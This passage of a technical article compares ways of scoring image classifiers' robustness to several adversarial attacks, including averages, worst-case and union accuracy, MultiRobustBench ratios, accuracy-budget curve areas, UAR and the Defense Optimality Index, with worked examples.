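One remedy is to make near-copies share their weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) develop this idea in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* for benchmarks that combine several tasks. They note that designers of such benchmarks usually choose any weights arbitrarily. In their scheme, the designer chooses how to measure the distance between tasks, and a formula then gives similar tasks similar weights. Adding a near-copy of one task hardly affects the weights of distant tasks. If the scheme were applied to attacks, the three near-identical attacks in the example above would share about half the total weight, and the average would return to about 50%.

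Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance between attacks to the designer's judgement. Two attacks might count as close because they allow similar changes to an image, or because they cause the same images to be misclassified. A rotation and a pixel-noise attack are far apart by the first measure but could be close by the second, if some images are hard to classify under any attack.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter on a leaderboard that averages six tests of language models' abilities. The tests involve no attacker, but the arithmetic is the same. Two of the six rank models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), so whatever they both measure counts twice. When Sha and Zhao drew the weights at random, the top model changed 38% of the time.

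### What the average is good for

The average gives a simple measure of how much accuracy a model loses by defending against several attacks at once. Tramèr and Boneh compare their jointly trained models with specialists, each adversarially trained against a single attack. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ specialist reached 71.0% and the ℓ1 specialist 66.2% on their own attacks. A model that matched both would average 68.6%. Their best joint model averaged 64.1%, which is 4.5 points lower. For ℓ∞ changes and rotations on MNIST, matching both specialists would give an average of 93.0%, and the best joint model averaged 87.6%.

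The corresponding target for union accuracy, 66.2%, isolates the trade-off less well, because a model could match both specialists' accuracy and still fall below the target if it failed on different pictures under each attack.

The average doesn't show which attack a model handles worst, though, and a model with a good average may not be a good defense against someone who can choose the attack. Tramèr and Boneh describe a simple way to get the best possible average for ℓ∞ changes and rotations on CIFAR-10. Rotating or shifting a picture leaves black pixels at its edges, so a program could send pictures with black edges to the rotation specialist and all others to the ℓ∞ specialist. The program's union accuracy might not be the best possible.

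Averages also distinguish defenses when their worst-case scores are all close to zero. Dai and colleagues' MultiRobustBench leaderboard covers 16 defended CIFAR-10 models, nine kinds of attack and 20 strengths of each. Its scores divide each accuracy by a specialist's, as the next section explains. The three best average scores are 67.76, 65.44 and 63.54. For the worst attack, every model does worse than random guessing, and the three best scores are 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, which show little about progress.

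The average score may not measure progress against an attacker. In one study, adding a million synthetic images to the training data raised the average score but left the worst-attack score about the same. Training for longer raised the average but lowered the worst-attack score, which would help an attacker who could choose which attack to use.

When the attack frequencies are known and don't change, the weighted average is the accuracy the user should expect. Fog and lens blur come closest to meeting this condition because, unlike attackers, they don't respond to the model. Suppose the operator of defense A finds that attacks 1, 2 and 3 made up 50%, 45% and 5% of last month's attempts. The weighted average is 82%. If the attackers discover that attack 3 usually works and switch to it, accuracy falls to 20%. The operator's frequencies may also be wrong, because the log contains only the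 attacks that somebody noticed.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, describe an arms race in online advertising, where advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. In a 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues represent the attacks available to an attacker as a set that only grows. They consider worst-case measures more realistic than the average for security-critical uses, because attackers are likely to keep exploiting any weakness they find.

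Weighting attacks equally is still a decision about which attacks matter, even when nobody knows how often each one occurs. The benchmark of Kang and colleagues averages scores over six attacks that defenders are not supposed to train on: ℓ1 changes, elastic warps, JPEG distortions, fog, snow and a patterned noise called Gabor. Fog and snow both simulate weather, so weather makes up a third of the score. Kang and colleagues test each attack at six budgets and warn that a poor choice of budgets can make an attack look artificially strong or weak. They want to measure how well a defense copes with unfamiliar attacks, and a later section discusses whether such an average predicts that.

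An evaluator can at least show how much a ranking depends on the weights. In the running example, if attacks 1 and 2 have equal weight, A has the highest average when attack 3's weight is below about 38%. Above that, C has the highest average, and above 54%, B also has a higher average than A.

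## The worst single attack, and scores relative to specialist models

An evaluator who does not want to choose weights can look only at each defense's weakest column. *Worst-single-attack accuracy* is the lowest per-attack accuracy in the pool:

$$W=\min_{1\le j\le k}\mathrm{acc}_j=\min_{1\le j\le k}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{ij}$$

The score on the worst single attack is also the lowest weighted average any choice of weights can produce, because moving weight away from that attack can never lower the average. In the running example, each of the three summaries has a different winner.

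| Defense | Average accuracy | Worst-single-attack accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **63.3%** | 20% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% | **50%** |
| C | 60% | **60%** | 20% |

The figures in each row never increase from left to right. The drop from the average to the worst single attack shows how uneven a defense is across attacks. The further drop to the union is the share of inputs on which the worst single attack fails but another attack succeeds. A loses 43.3 points between the average and the worst single attack, then another 20 at the union. C loses 40 points, all at the union, and B loses none.

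A developer can raise A's worst-single-attack accuracy only by improving accuracy under attack 3, until that reaches the 80% that A has under attack 2. C has the same accuracy under all three attacks, so its score rises only if all three improve. Neither score depends on which inputs the defense classifies correctly, only on how many under each attack.

### Two figures called "worst case"

Researchers use "worst case" for both *W* and union accuracy, even in two papers with the same lead author, Sihui Dai. MultiRobustBench finds the worst attack once for the whole test set, which gives *W*. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* finds it separately for each picture, which gives union accuracy.

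That second paper reports both per-attack and union accuracy, so its results show how far the two can differ. Two CIFAR-10 models were trained against ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks one after another, one of them with an added penalty on how far an attack can move the network's outputs. Both were weakest against ℓ∞ attacks, with accuracies of 36.02% without the penalty and 36.39% with it, but their union accuracies were 29.44% and 34.92%. The model without the penalty classified 6.58% of the test pictures correctly under the ℓ∞ attack but incorrectly under at least one other attack, compared with 1.47% for the model with the penalty. Much of this difference probably comes from StAdv, against which the penalty raised accuracy from 44.8% to 58.5%.

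Worst single-attack accuracy and union accuracy can also rank models in opposite orders. Two models were trained against ℓ2 changes and tested on twelve attacks. The first, trained with a penalty on output changes caused by random Gaussian noise, had a lowest per-attack accuracy of 16.54% and a union accuracy of 4.18%. The second, trained with a penalty on differences between the outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, scored 13.41% and 5.40%. The first model did better on the worst single attack and on average, but worse on the union. A third model, trained against ℓ∞ changes, kept at least 26.57% accuracy under each of the twelve attacks, but classified only 8.36% of the pictures correctly under all twelve.

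### How MultiRobustBench builds its scores

Dai and colleagues describe robustness as a game in which a fixed set of attacks can occur at test time, and the defender may know only some of them during training. The defender wins if the model's error is within a chosen factor of the lowest error that any model could achieve.

Dai and colleagues consider three ways to handle errors from several attacks. An evaluator can use the expected error, given how often each attack occurs, or the largest error under any single attack, or can list the errors and set a separate threshold for each attack. Dai and colleagues suggest that such a list can model robustness against the union of attacks, but meeting a threshold on each attack does not ensure high union accuracy. Defense C, for example, would pass a 60% accuracy threshold on all three attacks, but its union accuracy is 20%.

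The leaderboard uses the list. For each attack *j* it computes a *competitiveness ratio*,

$$\mathrm{CR}_j = 100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}_j}{\mathrm{acc}^*_j}$$

where acc*ⱼ is the best accuracy that any model could achieve against that attack. Nobody knows this value, so Dai and colleagues substitute the accuracy of a specialist for that attack. They use ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, and average over three training runs. A ratio of 100 means that the defense does as well as the specialist, and a defense that does better can score above 100.

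The leaderboard then summarizes the ratios in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{CR}_j,\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=\min_{1\le j\le k}\mathrm{CR}_j$$

Suppose that specialists in the running example reach 90% against attack 1, 80% against attack 2 and 60% against attack 3.

| Defense | Ratio, attack 1 | Ratio, attack 2 | Ratio, attack 3 | Average ratio | Worst ratio |
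|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 33.3 | 77.8 | 33.3 |
| B | 55.6 | 62.5 | 83.3 | 67.1 | 55.6 |
| C | 66.7 | 75 | 100 | 80.6 | 66.7 |

C now has the best average as well, because a point of accuracy under attack 3 counts one and a half times as much as a point under attack 1. The division also changes which attack is worst. B and C each make the same number of errors under all three attacks, but their ratios to the specialist are lowest under attack 1.

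The minimum runs over whole columns of the table, so B gets no credit for failing on the same inputs each time. (One column is itself a small union. Two of the benchmark's attacks search for changes that are small in LPIPS, a distance based on how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures, and a picture counts as lost if either attack breaks it.)

The benchmark could report a union score, since it searches for the smallest strength at which each type of attack succeeds on each picture. Dai and colleagues decided against one because a single overpowering attack would drag down every defense's union accuracy.

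### What the leaderboard found

The 2023 leaderboard tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, StAdv and elastic warps, ReColor, two attacks that alter a picture's JPEG-compressed form, and the LPIPS attacks. Each type has 20 evenly spaced strengths, which makes 180 attacks. The scores also include unaltered pictures as a 181st column.

Many of the attack strengths far exceed those used in training. For example, the ℓ2 attacks have budgets of up to 2.5, while the models trained on ℓ2 changes used a budget of about 0.5. The model with the best average score had trained against attacks that cover 16 of the 181 columns. The table lists the top three models on each score.

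| Training | Accuracy without attack | Average ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 (1st) | not in top three |
| ℓ2, with a million synthetic pictures | 91.79% | 65.44 (2nd) | not in top three |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 81.45% | 63.54 (3rd) | not in top three |
| LPIPS, with a penalty on output differences | 72.47% | 4th to 6th | 3.30 (1st) |
| LPIPS | 71.58% | 4th to 6th | 3.04 (2nd) |
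| Random changes only, no attacks | 72.14% | 4th to 6th | 2.47 (3rd) |

The three models that lead on the worst ratio rank fourth to sixth on the average and are the least accurate of all 16 models on unaltered pictures. Dai and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off between ordinary accuracy and worst-case robustness.

According to slides Dai and colleagues presented in 2023, attacks that move pixels generally determine the worst-case scores. The highest average any defense reached was 38.48 over the elastic attacks and 50.35 over StAdv, by models that ranked seventh and sixth overall, respectively.

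A worst ratio of 3.30 is very low. A program that answers "cat" for every picture is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set under any attack. No specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, so the program's ratio is at least 10 in every column, about three times the leader's worst score. The leaderboard's rules would exclude this program because they require a model whose outputs respond to small changes in the picture. The trained models do worse than the program because their answers depend on the picture, which an attacker can change.

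This also affects how to read the finding that longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case one. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, and tested a saved copy every five epochs. When they trained against ℓ∞ changes, almost all the fall in the worst ratio came in the first 50 epochs. They point out that an untrained network keeps about 10% accuracy even under the worst attack because it is guessing. Part of the decline therefore comes from the network learning to classify.

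Guessing does not fully explain the results of the run with LPIPS attacks. In that run, the ratio for elastic attacks kept dropping, while the ratios for most other types were highest near the end of training. The elastic ratio was the lowest, so it alone determined the worst-case score. Adding elastic attacks to the training barely changed these curves.

Extra data had a similar effect on the LPIPS-trained models. A million synthetic images raised the average ratio to 69.14 but hardly changed the worst ratio. That average is above the leaderboard's best, but Dai and colleagues used weaker ℓp attacks in this experiment and caution against comparing the two. The extra images improved robustness to LPIPS, ℓp and JPEG attacks, reduced it for StAdv and ReColor, and did not help against elastic attacks.

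The finding that extra data helps only the average depends on which attacks the model trained against. With ℓ∞ training, extra data again helped only the average. With ℓ2 training it lowered the worst ratio, and with training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together it raised both scores.

### What dividing by a specialist changes

Dividing by the specialist's accuracy corrects for attacks that are hard for every model. A model might have 11% accuracy under one attack, where the specialist has 12%, and 45% under another, where the specialist has 75%. The first attack is the worst by raw accuracy, though the specialist does almost no better. The ratios are 92% and 60%, so the second attack is the worst by ratio, and the specialist's accuracy shows that the model has room to improve on it.

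But someone who relies on the model still faces an attack that succeeds on 89% of pictures. A high ratio means that a defense is close to what adversarial training achieved against a given attack, which can be a low standard.

Averaging the ratios is the same as summing the accuracies with each attack weighted in proportion to 1/acc*ⱼ. A point of accuracy under an attack where the specialist scores 15% counts six times as much as a point under one where it scores 90%. Specialists do worse as the benchmark's budgets increase, so the score gives each point the most weight under large changes that even a specialist mostly fails to withstand.

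This depends on dividing accuracies. The game that Dai and colleagues start from compares errors, which gives more weight to shortfalls where accuracy is high. Suppose a defense has 90% accuracy against one attack, where the specialist has 95%, and 10% against another, where the specialist has 20%. The accuracy ratios are 94.7% and 50%, so the second result looks much worse. If errors are compared instead, the first looks worse, because the defense makes twice as many errors as the specialist against the first attack and only one-eighth more against the second.

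The scores also depend on how the specialist models are built. A larger network or more training data might improve the specialists more for some attacks than for others, which would change the ratios by different amounts. Dai and colleagues chose ResNet-18 because it takes little compute to train, and they note that keeping the specialists fixed lets the scores reflect improvements in network design. The three models with the highest averages all use a wider network than the specialists, so their scores reflect the network as well as the training method. The specialists also have a slight advantage, because Dai and colleagues kept each one from the epoch at which it did best on the test images.

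An appendix to the paper shows how much the division affects the ranking. It reverses the order of operations, first summarizing the accuracies and then dividing by the same summary of the specialists' accuracies:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{exp}}=100\times\frac{\sum_j \mathrm{acc}_j}{\sum_j \mathrm{acc}^*_j},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{max}}=100\times\frac{\min_j \mathrm{acc}_j}{\min_j \mathrm{acc}^*_j}$$

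(The formula on the left assumes equal weights. For a single type of attack, it gives UAR, an earlier score by Kang and colleagues covered in the next section.) The denominators are now the same for every defense, so these scores rank defenses as raw average accuracy and worst-single-attack accuracy would. In the running example, A regains first place on the average, with 82.6 to C's 78.3. On the leaderboard, the top three on the average keep their order. The top three on the worst case change places, and the third, which was never trained on an attack, becomes the best of the 16 models by worst-single-attack accuracy.

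Another limitation is that a single model may be unable to match every specialist. In an extreme case, a two-class task that Tramèr and Boneh analyzed, no classifier's accuracies against the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attackers can add up to more than 100%. If each specialist has 90% accuracy against its own attack, the average ratio of a single model's accuracy to the specialists' can be at most 55.6%.

### Reading the 3.30

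The best worst-case score is 3.30%, meaning that the model's accuracy under its worst attack is 3.30% of the specialist's accuracy. The 2024 position paper by Dai and colleagues twice reports this ratio as an accuracy. If the specialist's accuracy were 50%, the model's would be 1.65%. The model's accuracy would be 3.30% only if the specialist's were 100%, so the position paper if anything overstates the model's robustness. The mistake does not weaken the paper's argument that existing defenses fail against some attacks, but the number is not comparable with accuracies from other papers.

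### Changes since 2023

In December 2025 the MultiRobustBench website still described nine attacks at 20 strengths and two CIFAR-10 rankings, one for each kind of ratio. The list of defenses has grown, however, and *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) quotes a leaderboard score of 52.17 for E-AT, a fine-tuning method that was not among the original 16 entries.

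Their own method, CAS, trains on one attack at a time and keeps adjusting how often it picks each attack according to how much recent training steps helped. They tested it on the benchmark with four network designs, comparing each with a leaderboard entry of the same design. CAS had a higher average ratio in one comparison (61.87 to 58.74) and a lower one in the other three, by 0.28 to 2.49 points. Where it lost by 2.49 points, it used less than a tenth as much computation as the leaderboard entry. None of its scores reached the 2023 leader's 67.76.

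CAS trains on 21 types of attack, including elastic warps, JPEG changes and one of the two LPIPS attacks. None of the original 16 models had trained on elastic or JPEG attacks, so their scores mostly measured robustness to unfamiliar attacks. The score for CAS partly measures robustness to types of attack it trained on, and the ratio does not adjust for this. Wang and colleagues report only the average ratio, so their results do not show whether training on elastic attacks raises the worst-case score.

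## Area under the accuracy-budget curve

MultiRobustBench treats one kind of attack at 20 strengths as 20 separate columns. An evaluator can instead join the 20 results into an *accuracy-budget curve*, which plots per-attack accuracy against the budget ε, and report the area under it. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs and can't rise, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make every smaller change.

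An input drops out of the curve at its *minimal distance*, the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on it. Let *d*ᵢ be the minimal distance of input *i*, with *d*ᵢ = 0 if the model gets the input wrong without any attack. The accuracy at budget ε is then

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{d_i>\varepsilon\}$$

One way to measure the curve is to run a fixed-budget attack at each of many budgets. The other is to run a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change to each input that causes a misclassification, so a single run covers every budget. Scionis and colleagues built a minimum-norm attack from a version of projected gradient descent by lowering the budget after each success and raising it after each failure.

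### Why one budget can mislead

RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for defended image classifiers, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one budget per norm. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports finding no rigorous justification for the customary ℓ∞ budget of about 0.03. The usual argument, that a change this small leaves the true label intact, would support other budgets just as well.

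Two models' accuracy-budget curves can cross, so comparing them at a single budget can hide a change in ranking. Scionis and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 model that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes with a model trained only against ℓ∞ changes. Under ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ∞-trained model was more accurate at the customary budget of 0.5 (70.3% against 58.9%), but the order reversed at larger budgets.

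### The area is a mean distance

Consider the curve for a single input. It stays at 1 until the budget reaches *d*ᵢ and is 0 from then on, so the area under it is a rectangle of height 1 and width *d*ᵢ. If the evaluator stops at a maximum budget *E* and the input is still correct there, the width is *E* instead:

$$\int_0^E \mathbf{1}\{d_i>\varepsilon\}\,d\varepsilon=\min(d_i,E)$$

The full curve is the average of these single-input curves, so its area is the average of their areas:

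$$\int_0^E \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(d_i,E)$$

The area up to *E* therefore equals the mean minimal distance, with every distance above *E* counted as *E*. Dividing by *E* gives a normalized area between 0 and 1, which is the model's expected accuracy against an attacker whose budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *E*. This averages accuracy over budgets, not over kinds of attack, so high accuracy at one budget can make up for low accuracy at another.

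Like measured accuracy, measured area is an upper bound on the true value, and it can be loose. Liang and colleagues ran two minimum-norm attacks on the same model and 88 CIFAR-10 images. The mean ℓ1 distance was 13.92 with FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and 12.02 with their own solver. Switching from FAB to their solver would cut the area under the whole curve by about 14%.

Liang and colleagues prefer minimal distances to accuracy at a fixed budget. A minimal distance shows how fragile each input is, not only whether an attack within the budget succeeds.

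### Four inputs and two defenses

Suppose defense P has minimal distances of 1, 1, 8 and 8 on four inputs, and defense Q has a minimal distance of 3 on all four.

| Measure | Defense P | Defense Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at budget 2 | 50% | **100%** |
| Accuracy at budget 4 | **50%** | 0% |
| Normalized area up to budget 4 | 62.5% | **75%** |
| Normalized area up to budget 8 | **56.25%** | 37.5% |

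Up to a budget of 8, P's area is (1 + 1 + 8 + 8)/4 = 4.5, and dividing by 8 gives 56.25%. Q's area is 3, or 37.5%. If the budget range stops at 4, P's two large distances count as 4 each, so its area drops to 2.5 while Q's stays at 3. P has the larger area whenever the range extends past 5.

The accuracy curves cross at budget 3. If the range ends between 3 and 5, Q still has the larger area because of its lead at small budgets, even though P is more accurate at the top of the range.

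Over a long range of budgets, a few very robust inputs can raise the area substantially. A third defense with distances of 0, 0, 0 and 16 gets three of the four inputs wrong even without an attack. Its normalized area up to budget 16 is 25%, compared with 18.75% for Q, which gets all four right at any budget below 3.

Real distances are lopsided in a similar way. The solver with the mean ℓ1 distance of 12.02 had a median of 7.29, because a minority of pictures with much larger distances pull up the mean. Reporting the median as well would help, since it is roughly the budget at which accuracy drops to 50%.

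### UAR and mUAR

Kang and colleagues proposed a score in 2019 that adds up accuracies along the curve and compares the total with a specialist's. *Unforeseen Attack Robustness*, or UAR, measures how a model *M* copes with one type of attack *A*, preferably one that its designers did not train it on:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}^*(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

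Here acc* is the specialist's accuracy, the best that Kang and colleagues reached at that budget. The ImageNet-100 specialists are ResNet-50 networks. Kang and colleagues recommend keeping these reference values for defenses that use a different network, so that scores stay comparable.

The reference values also save computing time. On ImageNet-100, testing a new defense at one budget took about one GPU hour, whereas adversarial training took at least 192 GPU hours.

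*mUAR* is the plain mean of UAR over the six attacks in the benchmark:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}(M)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{A}\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)$$

#### Choosing the six budgets

In a summary for OpenAI, Kang and colleagues warn that testing over too narrow a range of budgets can reverse a conclusion. When they tested ℓ∞-trained models against ℓ2 attacks, the training looked helpful over one narrow range and harmful over another.

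They start with a budget so small that a specialist's accuracy is close to that of an ordinary model on unaltered pictures. They then double the budget until the specialist's accuracy falls below 25% or people can no longer recognize the pictures. From these budgets they choose the six at which the specialist's accuracies best match those for ℓ∞ changes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 (out of 255). They calibrate on specialists because an attack on an undefended model succeeds using little of its budget, which hides how much damage the attack can do.

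The match is close at small budgets but not at large ones, as the specialists' accuracies on ImageNet-100 show (in percent).

| Attack | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 | Budget 5 | Budget 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 |
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 |

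Even the JPEG specialist misclassifies almost every image under the strongest JPEG attack, while the fog specialist still classifies nearly two thirds of images correctly under the strongest fog attack.

Because the budgets mostly double, the sum in UAR is closer to an area on a logarithmic axis than to the area in the previous formulas. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 1 to 2 is as wide as the step from 16 to 32, whereas on an ordinary axis that ends at 32, the step from 16 to 32 takes up half the range. This difference can change a ranking. At budgets 1, 2, 4 and 8, defense P has accuracies of 50%, 50%, 50% and 0%, for a mean of 37.5%. Defense Q has 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, for a mean of 50%. Q has the higher mean over these doubling budgets, but P has the larger area on an ordinary axis over the same range.

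#### A ratio of sums

UAR sums the accuracies across budgets and then divides, whereas MultiRobustBench's competitiveness ratio divides at each budget and then averages. Suppose a model has accuracies of 40% and 10% at two budgets where the specialist has 80% and 10%. UAR's method gives 50/90, or 55.6%, while the competitiveness ratio's method gives the mean of 50% and 100%, or 75%.

UAR is a ratio of sums, which equals a weighted mean of the ratios at each budget, with weights proportional to the specialist's accuracy. For ℓ∞ attacks, the smallest budget has 23.3% of the weight and the largest has 3.6%. This weighting keeps the score stable where the specialist has almost no accuracy left. If a model improved from 1.1% to 2.2% under the strongest JPEG attack, a mean of the six ratios would rise by 16.7 points, while UAR would rise by 0.3 points. The drawback is that UAR barely changes when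 a model improves at the budgets where specialists are least accurate.

Across attacks, mUAR does the opposite and takes a mean of ratios, as the competitiveness ratio does.

#### What the two scores found

Kang and colleagues trained models against ℓ∞ changes of increasing budget. As the training budget rose from 4 to 32, UAR for ℓ∞ attacks increased from 72.1 to 88.1, with a peak of 89.1 at 16, while mUAR fell from 42.3 to 31.8. They conclude that the training increasingly fitted the models to ℓ∞ changes at the expense of other kinds. The area under the ℓ∞ curve covers a wide range of budgets, but on its own it would have shown the change as an improvement.

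Training against ℓ2 changes worked better, reaching an mUAR of 50.7, compared with 14.0 for an undefended model. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes together took twice the computation and reached 50.9.

Since mUAR is an average, it can rise while one attack remains as damaging as before. AugMix, a training method that mixes randomly altered copies of each picture and uses no attacks, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2. Its UAR for fog rose from 15.8 to 28.6, but its UAR for JPEG attacks stayed at 1.8.

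### The 2023 revision drops the area

Kang and colleagues revised the paper in 2023, with Maximilian Kaufmann as the new first author, and replaced the attacks and the score. The revision provides 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and builds the benchmark on eight core attacks: JPEG, elastic warps, wood-grain patterns, "glitch" effects, coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope"), pixelation, snow and Gabor noise. Fog and ℓ1 changes are no longer core attacks.

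The new score, *UA2* (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), is the mean accuracy over the eight attacks, each at a single budget:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(M)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,M)$$

It involves no specialists and no sum over budgets. The revision defines low, medium and high versions, with different budgets, and uses the medium one for its main results. A human study checked that people could still tell what the pictures showed at that level. Dai and colleagues say they used only eight attacks and three strengths because evaluating on ImageNet takes so much computation.

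The benchmark is called ImageNet-UA in both versions, but the scores are not comparable. An undefended ResNet-50 has an mUAR of 13.2 in the earlier version and a UA2 of 1.6% in the revision, which also uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes. UA2 is easier to interpret because it is an accuracy, not a fraction of a specialist's accuracy. But it again uses only one budget per attack, and two defenses could swap ranks between the medium and high versions of UA2.

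ℓ2 training kept its advantage when models were scored by UA2. A ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 changes had a UA2 of 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for one trained against ℓ∞ changes, although the second was more accurate under ℓ∞ attack. Larger ℓ∞ training budgets were harmful in the 2019 experiments, but here doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised UA2 from 7.9% to 10.0%. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the 2019 experiments used budgets up to 32/255 and the decline they found was under other attacks.

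### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues also use the area under the curve, but they compare each defense with other defenses rather than with specialists. For every test picture, they take the largest minimal distance that any defense in a fixed pool achieves. The *defense frontier* is the curve of an imaginary defense that matches this distance on every picture. The *Defense Optimality Index* (DOI) is the area under a defense's curve divided by the area under the frontier, with both areas measured up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.

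No defense in the pool has a minimal distance above that budget on any picture, so the cap in the area identity never applies. The index therefore simplifies to a ratio of total distances:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_{i} d_i(f)}{\sum_{i}\max_{g} d_i(g)}$$

If P and Q were the whole pool, the best distances would be 3, 3, 8 and 8, which add up to 22. P's distances add up to 18, for a DOI of 81.8%, and Q's add up to 12, for 54.5%.

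The denominator is the same for every defense, so ranking by DOI is the same as ranking by mean minimal distance. Adding a very strong defense to the pool lowers all existing scores by the same proportion but cannot reorder them. The simplification also qualifies the claim that DOI does not depend on a choice of budget. Nobody has to pick a reference ε, but the range still extends to the largest distance that any defense achieves on any picture, which favors defenses like P.

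#### How much rankings shift

To show that ranking defenses at a single budget is unreliable, Scionis and colleagues recomputed the AutoAttack rankings of 20 CIFAR-10 defenses and ten ImageNet defenses at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 attacks, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places across those budgets. Under ℓ∞ attacks, all ten ImageNet defenses moved by at least two places.

These counts probably overstate the problem for anyone choosing between reasonable budgets. At budgets near zero, the ranking is close to a ranking by accuracy on unaltered pictures. At very large budgets, most accuracies are close to zero, and a few pictures can determine several places in the ranking.

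A more direct test compares the DOI ranking with the ranking at the customary budget, using the same attacks for both. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, two models whose training included ℓ1 perturbations move the most. The table compares them with two ℓ∞-trained models that they overtake.

| Trained against | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Rank of 20 | DOI | Rank of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14th | 73.9% | 3rd |
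| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ (Maini and colleagues) | 58.9% | 15th | 60.4% | 7th |
| ℓ∞, first model | 70.3% | 5th | 59.5% | 8th |
| ℓ∞, second model | 70.1% | 6th | 58.3% | 9th |

The ℓ1-trained model is a real counterpart of defense P. It misclassifies more pictures at small budgets than the second ℓ∞-trained model, but its mean minimal distance is 27% larger because the pictures it still gets right need much larger changes before it misclassifies them.

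Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, ranking the same 20 defenses by area instead of by accuracy at a single budget moves none of them more than two places, apart from ties. The results therefore give a strong reason to report curves for ℓ2 and a weaker one for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at their customary budgets.

#### Dependence on the attacks

Scionis and colleagues computed the index at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. The ranking was the same at all three levels in six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm. One exception was CIFAR-10 with the ℓ0 norm, which measures a change by how many pixels it alters. The score of the model by Maini and colleagues rose from 60.8% to 64.6% there as the attacks became stronger. More queries can't increase the distances found for a model, so the score must have risen because the best distances, which form the denominator, shrank by a larger proportion than this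 model's own.

Comparing these curves can also save effort. If a new defense's curve after 4,000 queries already lies entirely below an established defense's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new one without running the full 12,000-query test, since further queries can only lower its curve. This doesn't prove that the new defense is truly less robust, because a better attack could lower the established defense's curve too.

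All the attacks in the pool are gradient-based, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not test defenses that mask gradients faithfully. Such a defense could inflate the frontier and so lower the scores of defenses that don't mask gradients, without changing how those defenses rank against one another.

### Combining area with a worst case per input

Within one norm, an evaluator can use both the area, which summarizes accuracy across budgets, and the per-input worst case, which is taken across attacks. The area under the attack frontier of Scionis and colleagues is the mean, over inputs, of the smallest distance that any attack found. They compute DOI from such distances, so it already includes a worst case over several attacks.

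This works because all the distances have the same unit. Taking the smallest of an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ distance would be meaningless, because it would always return the ℓ∞ distance and the other two attacks would have no influence on the score. For any given change, the ℓ∞ size is never larger than the ℓ2 size, which is never larger than the ℓ1 size, so the true minimal distances follow the same order on every picture. On the 88 CIFAR-10 pictures that Liang and colleagues tested, their solver found mean minimal distances of 12.02 for ℓ1, 1.00 for ℓ2 and 0.0298 for ℓ∞.

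One remedy is to divide each distance by a reference budget for its norm, but then the budgets determine which attack looks worst. Jin and colleagues used two sets of budgets in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Dividing the three means by each set gives the following results.

| Reference budgets (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 3.80 | 2.00 | 1.00 | ℓ1 |
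| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.00 | ℓ2 |

The calibration by Kang and colleagues offers another common scale. At the third of their six budget levels, for example, the specialist against each attack has an accuracy between 76% and 80%. An evaluator could count a picture as misclassified at a given level if any attack succeeds on it there, then average the six union accuracies. The scale would be least trustworthy at the sixth level, where one specialist has 1.1% accuracy and another has 64.7%.

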